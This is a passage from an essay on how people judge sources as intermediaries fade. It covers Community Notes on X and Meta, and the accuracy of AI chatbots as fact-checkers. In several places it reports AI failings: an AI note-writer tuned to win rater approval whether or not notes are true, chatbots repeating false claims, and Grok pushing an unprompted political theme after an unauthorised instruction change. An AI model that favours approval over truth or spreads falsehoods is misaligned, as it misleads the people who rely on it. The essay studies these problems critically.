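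These ratings show that people like the notes, and Community Writer is designed to produce notes they will like. It searches the web and drafts a note, and other models discard the draft if they predict that raters won't find it helpful. The program also deletes notes whose early ratings look poor. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but it favours notes that raters approve of, whether or not they are true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, increasing persuasiveness tended to reduce accuracy. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and views, so we can't tell from their results whether the same thing is happening to notes.

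Notes may also share errors. Before 2025, unconnected volunteers wrote them. Now one company's program writes half of the notes that people see, and if it misreads a type of source, it may repeat the mistake in thousands of notes. Raters can catch these mistakes only if they open the links.

### Meta's change

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, which paid independent organisations to check posts, and adopt a system like X's (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). This is the clearest case of a company replacing an intermediary with a crowd.

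Meta said that by September 2026 more than 1.4 million people had signed up as contributors and had produced over 50,000 notes, and that 200 million Americans had seen one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that these numbers are little evidence of whether the notes work. They amount to one published note for every 28 contributors. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes only 6 per cent of proposed notes, citing *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its policies.

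An independent comparison is less favourable to Community Notes than Meta's totals. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The comparison favours the professional fact-checkers because it starts from their list, and volunteers may have corrected posts that the website missed.

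The two groups also choose different targets. The November 2026 midterm elections were the first nationwide American vote since the change. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that volunteers wrote notes on politicians' posts, but that some of their notes did not check a fact.

Meta still uses professional fact-checkers outside the United States, though perhaps not for long. The Oversight Board thought community notes could improve debate if Meta made them fast, numerous and hard to manipulate, but warned against introducing them under repressive governments, during conflicts and in some elections. Bridging needs people from opposed camps who can rate notes honestly, and they may be hard to find where disagreeing with the government is dangerous. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers with an interest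 in the matter, welcomed the Board's advice that Meta keep working with independent checkers.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the public cannot yet see the notes and that independent fact-checking continues during the test. But Meta has suggested that its work with fact-checkers there could end, according to *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026).

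### Where the judging went

None of these systems ends source judgment. Blogs came closest to removing the intermediary, and their readers had to assess writers themselves. Wikipedia gave the job to volunteer editors. Heesen and Bright would give much of it to voters and certified experts, at least until a journal had reviewed the paper. Community Notes removes the author's name, which gives raters more reason to look at a note's content. But the program keeps a record of each rater, and the notes rely on links to outside sources.

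People therefore go on using cues when an institution disappears, as critics of disintermediation argue, but these critics wrongly assume that the signals disappear with it. People build new ones, and some are better than those they replace. Bridging, for example, distinguishes agreement within one camp from agreement across two, which a reader can seldom do by counting supporters. The new signals do harm when they measure something other than reliability, as popularity does when each voter copies the previous one.

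Goldman's point about free riding applies beyond blogs. Bloggers link to newspapers, Wikipedia's editors cite journals, and writers of notes cite fact-checkers. Somebody has to pay for these sources, but a platform can use them for free. Meta stopped paying for fact-checks in the United States when it ended its programme there, but its volunteers can still cite them as long as others pay to produce them.

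## Can AI assistants take the intermediaries' place?

A reader who doubts a post can ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok about almost any subject and get an answer in seconds, instead of waiting a day for a note. If the resident asks about fluoride, the assistant may search the web and blend the Cochrane review, the EPA's plan, the dentists' objection and a few blogs into four paragraphs.

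A reader of the dentists' statement knows from the first line that dentists wrote it. When an assistant blends that statement with other sources, she may have to open links to find out who said what, and the answer may reduce the sources' disagreement to "some experts disagree". So she mostly judges the assistant instead of the sources, which saves effort, as relying on any intermediary does. But Cochrane has a record on medical evidence in particular, whereas an assistant answers questions about everything, and she can infer little from its success with recipes about how it handles toxicology.

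### Who asks, and who opens the links

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people across its markets use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025. The share is 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest, and only 1 per cent of people call AI their main source of news. More people may use chatbots for health questions, as KFF found in 2024 that 17 per cent of American adults asked them for health information at least once a month.

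Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is, so some people now also delegate the assessment of sources.

In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about links, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Only 9 per cent used chatbots for news, so this is a little under half of those users, assuming they remember their habits correctly. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something.

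### How accurate are the answers?

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common questions, such as whether Trump could run for a third term. They graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025). DW reports that of more than 3,000 answers, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious sourcing faults and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences and may grade them strictly, but strict grading alone would be unlikely to explain major inaccuracies in 20 per cent of answers.

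Tests with false claims gave different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) adds that the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero over the same year. If all the remaining answers rejected the false claim, correct rejections also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. Whether the newer chatbots were better depends on how much worse it is to give a false answer than no answer.

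By mid-July 2026 the results had improved, at least on propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed that the falsehood was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the claims.

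NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Google objected that such questions are rare, which is fair, since the test is little evidence of how these tools handle everyday questions.

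An AI assistant's answer can also depend on the language of the question. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes another test, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53 per cent of the time, mainly because they often declined to respond.

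### Asking Grok

X users can publicly ask Grok, the platform's own chatbot, whether a claim is true. Dawn reported that "Hey @Grok, is this true?" had become a common query by mid-2025. Grok's early record was poor. AFP's *Grok churns out fake facts about Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a study that found Grok's answers about that conflict inaccurate and contradictory. After a new war began in February 2026, ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) found that Grok gave wrong times and places for footage, misidentified real material as fake, and changed its answer depending on the wording or language of the question.

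ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, examined a year of Grok's replies that mentioned the service. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material, but at other times answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in five months of testing chatbots on claims it was investigating. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all said that an AI-generated picture of the Earth from the Artemis II space mission was real. After Full Fact published its articles, some chatbots corrected themselves and cited the articles, but both Gemini 2.5 models still said the picture was real. The errors suggest that chatbots are weakest in the first hours of a story, before a human has written anything for them to find, though a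 list of errors doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong.

### The circle

All these tests depend on someone deciding which answers are correct. NPR used NewsGuard's fact-checks, and the broadcasters used their own journalists' judgement. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* uses a similar problem to argue against trusting AI to police information. The designers of a misinformation detector cannot know that a claim it flags really is misinformation unless they know the detector is reliable, and they cannot know that it is reliable unless they know that the claims it flags really are misinformation.

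The designers could try to avoid this problem by using expert consensus as the standard for what is true. According to the paper, however, experts sometimes agree for practical reasons, and a consensus can change. Some points of agreement, such as that the sun is a star, will almost certainly last, but they are too few and too remote from politics to show how a detector handles a live dispute. The paper's example of a hard case is the phrase "killer vaccine". Some people did die after COVID-19 vaccination, though not necessarily because of it, and the phrase misleads mainly by implying a standard of safety that people rarely apply to anything else. A detector that checks for the usual signs of misinformation may miss this.

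The paper also distinguishes the internal trust that experts place in one another's findings, based on data and methods, from the external trust that non-experts place in those findings. Non-experts cannot assess the methods, so they need other signs that the findings are trustworthy. Human intermediaries can supply these signs because they know a particular public. For example, people whom hospitals have treated badly have evidence about hospitals that others lack, and a journalist they know can address it. The paper therefore argues for many human intermediaries who contest one another's claims, with AI as "only one more fallible intermediary among many".

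It concedes that dishonest intermediaries can win trust by the same methods as honest ones, which it calls the symmetry problem. It argues that admitting there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart is better than pretending to have one. The public then has the same difficulty deciding whom to trust as Ghanaians had when two respected bodies disagreed about the Ebola vaccine trials.

The argument is mainly aimed at AI that deletes or hides posts, and it is strongest there. An assistant that answers a question doesn't stop anyone else from speaking. It could still weaken contestation if people stopped hearing the rivals, or if nobody else saw the answer. Anyone can challenge a newspaper article because everyone reads the same one. Most of an assistant's answers appear in private conversations, where a toxicologist who could spot a mistake will never see them. Grok's public replies are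 better in this respect.

### Two ways out

Goldman's eclipse example suggests one way out of the circle. Testers can ask an assistant questions whose answers everyone will later know, such as who will win an election. Once the results are in, anyone can score its predictions without trusting the assistant or its designers. The same test works on newspapers and commentators, so the public can also use it to tell good intermediaries from bad ones.

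But the questions that get settled may be easier than the rest. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. If it got 78 of the 80 easy ones right, it got only 12 of the 20 hard ones, or 60 per cent. A resident who trusted its answer on fluoride and IQ because of the 90 per cent would be making a mistake, and that question may never be settled in a way she can see. The assistant's training data may also have included the answers to past questions, and by the time new ones are settled, the company may have replaced the model.

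The other way out needs no answer key. If three sources make unrelated mistakes, testers can work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree, and A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a general method for such problems in 1979. In the simplest case, each source judges many yes-or-no claims, does better than chance, and is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. Let x be twice a source's accuracy minus 1. For any two sources,

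2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = x₁ × x₂.

Three pairs give three equations in three unknowns. Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of claims, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so x₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Then x₁ is 0.8, which means source 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same method gives 80 per cent for source 2 and 70 per cent for source 3.

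So there is a way out of the circle, and it supports the paper's preference for many intermediaries. But it works only if the intermediaries' mistakes are unrelated, which may not be true of the assistants people compare.

### Reading what nobody has time to read

The optimistic case for assistants is that they could let citizens do some first-order assessment again. An assistant with access to the 671 fluoride studies could sort them by dose, pick out those that measured fluoride in urine, and explain dose-response curves as many times as the resident asked.

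A reader who asked an assistant would still be taking its word for what the studies contain, but she could check some of its claims. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found, according to NPR, that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabrications. If such claims are spread randomly, a reader who looks up ten claims has a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one that is unsupported. Ten lookups take an evening at most, and they give her some evidence about the hundreds of claims she did not check.

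Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed tools that would do more of this work. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes something like Community Notes for the whole internet, with AI writing the notes and predicting which ones readers of different views would find helpful. It estimates the cost at 1 to 10 cents for a short post, which is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader if the post has 10,000 readers. Like the notes on X, these could be wrong even if readers approved of them.

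Provenance tracing looks more useful for judging sources. A program would split a document into separate claims and trace each one through its citations to the original data, checking for circular citations and conflicts of interest. It would show the resident, for example, that four agencies' limits for dental fluorosis all rest on one study from 1942, a dependence that takes more patience than judgement to find.

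Another tool would collect a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises and score them against what happened. Goldman considers this kind of track record the best evidence, but novices can seldom get it. Forethought thinks the tool is more or less possible already, for between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person. For controversial subjects, it suggests letting users choose which sources to score against. A user who chose only sources from her own side would get scores that confirmed what she already thought.

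Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also warns of "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use, so a mediocre early tool could become hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals. Bovens and Hartmann's model shows how even careful users could become locked in. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure of a claim because her usual assistant made it. She tries a new assistant, which she thinks is 50 per cent likely to be reliable, and it denies the claim. If an unreliable assistant would deny it half the time, her estimate that the new one is reliable should fall to 17 per cent. If the old assistant was wrong, she now trusts the better assistant less because it gave the right answer.

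Forethought wants tools that outsiders can inspect, and suggests that public-spirited groups who cannot afford to build them should test tools built by others. It also thinks well-meaning developers should not hold back for fear of causing lock-in, since somebody's tool will be first anyway.

### How should a model weigh who said something?

An assistant that reads on someone's behalf also has to judge sources. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports on a preregistered study that collected 2,976 ratings of short policy arguments from six AI systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol. The study attributed the same texts to different sources. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored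 about the same under both names, 0.72 for College Republicans and 0.74 for CODEPINK, so the model was not simply marking CODEPINK down.

The effect of the name therefore depended on the content. Loi thinks the model probably scored the argument lower because an appeal to national security is unexpected from an anti-war group. GPT-4o showed little of this effect on any pair of sources tested. The study did not test the texts without a name attached, so, like Hovland and Weiss's experiment, it cannot show whether one name lowered the rating or the other raised it.

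In an earlier and looser set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent in how it treated arguments that went against their supposed author's leanings. In one conversation, it marked down an argument for Germany's limit on public debt because the politician named as its author belonged to a party that usually favours public investment. In another, it marked up an argument for reforming the limit because a fiscal conservative had supposedly made it, reasoning that the case must be strong to have overcome his ideology. People also find sources more persuasive when those sources argue against their own leanings, so either response makes some sense, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them.

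One remedy would be to make models ignore the names of sources. Loi calls this approach Platonic and accepts it for things a reader can inspect directly, such as a mathematical proof. But most claims about public questions rest on testimony, so a model that ignored their sources would discard evidence. Loi therefore prefers an approach he calls Liberal, in which designers give a model open principles for reasoning about sources instead of fixed verdicts. The model should give its reasons, say where its claims come from, respond to challenges, and give extra weight to a statement that required a real sacrifice from the speaker.

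Loi's most useful proposal is that models separate three questions: whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the source really said it. Suppose the resident pastes in a leaflet opposing fluoridation, apparently by local dentists. An assistant should tell her if it suspects a forgery and, separately, whether the leaflet's reasoning holds up. If the leaflet is genuine, the dentists have broken with decades of advice from their profession, which may have hurt them, but they have also taken the side that favours dentists' income. A fixed rule about statements against interest would not settle which matters more.

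But Loi's principles are harder to test than fixed rules. Two models could follow them faithfully and still give different assessments of a source, and a company could defend a biased model by saying that it had weighed the context. Loi accepts that turning the principles into standards an auditor could apply is future work.

### Answering for mistakes

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, which makes Gemini, set out a longer list of requirements in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They ask for proven competence in each field an assistant advises on, including the ability to recognise a firm consensus when a few dissenters are loud. They also want its claims to be open to refutation, so it should show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would change its conclusion. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own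 reasoning may be a plausible story produced afterwards, so links to evidence are more useful to the resident than that account.

They also point out that human experts are trustworthy partly because of the institutions around them, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. An assistant has few such safeguards. A toxicologist who misleads the town can lose her reputation, but when an assistant is wrong, only the company can answer for it, and the company may never hear of the mistake. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That helps the next person who asks, but not the people who had already read the false answer, for whom a newspaper would have printed a correction.

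Marchal and colleagues propose public logs of important changes to models and retractions of false outputs. Many assistants keep a record of past conversations, so they could also notify users who were given a claim that was later withdrawn. Newspapers can't do this for readers who bought a single copy.

### If everyone asks the same few models

Marchal and colleagues also worry that assistants trained on overlapping data for similar purposes will converge on the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. Elliot Kim and colleagues measured something close to this in "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate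 models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

Someone who asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT about the Artemis picture would have got wrong answers from all three companies' assistants, and might have stopped looking. Shared errors also make agreement a less reliable way to judge sources. Suppose two assistants run on the same model, always agree and are right 70 per cent of the time, while an independent newspaper is right 80 per cent of the time. The newspaper agrees with each assistant on 62 per cent of claims. The formula then gives the assistants an accuracy of 100 per cent and the newspaper, which is the most accurate of the three, only 62 per cent.

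Reliance on a few popular models would also give their owners unusual power. In May 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. That change was easy to notice, but a slight change in how an assistant described one side of a dispute might go unnoticed for months, because each user would see only their own conversations.

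Using several assistants therefore protects readers less than it seems to, and a second opinion is more useful if it comes from someone who has looked at different evidence. At present this is usually a person, such as a reporter who attended the meeting. Assistants also depend on such people. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when reliable sources on a subject are scarce, and that fact-checkers' articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. If assistants draw readers away from newsrooms and fact-checkers, they will create the same free-riding problem that Goldman saw in blogs.
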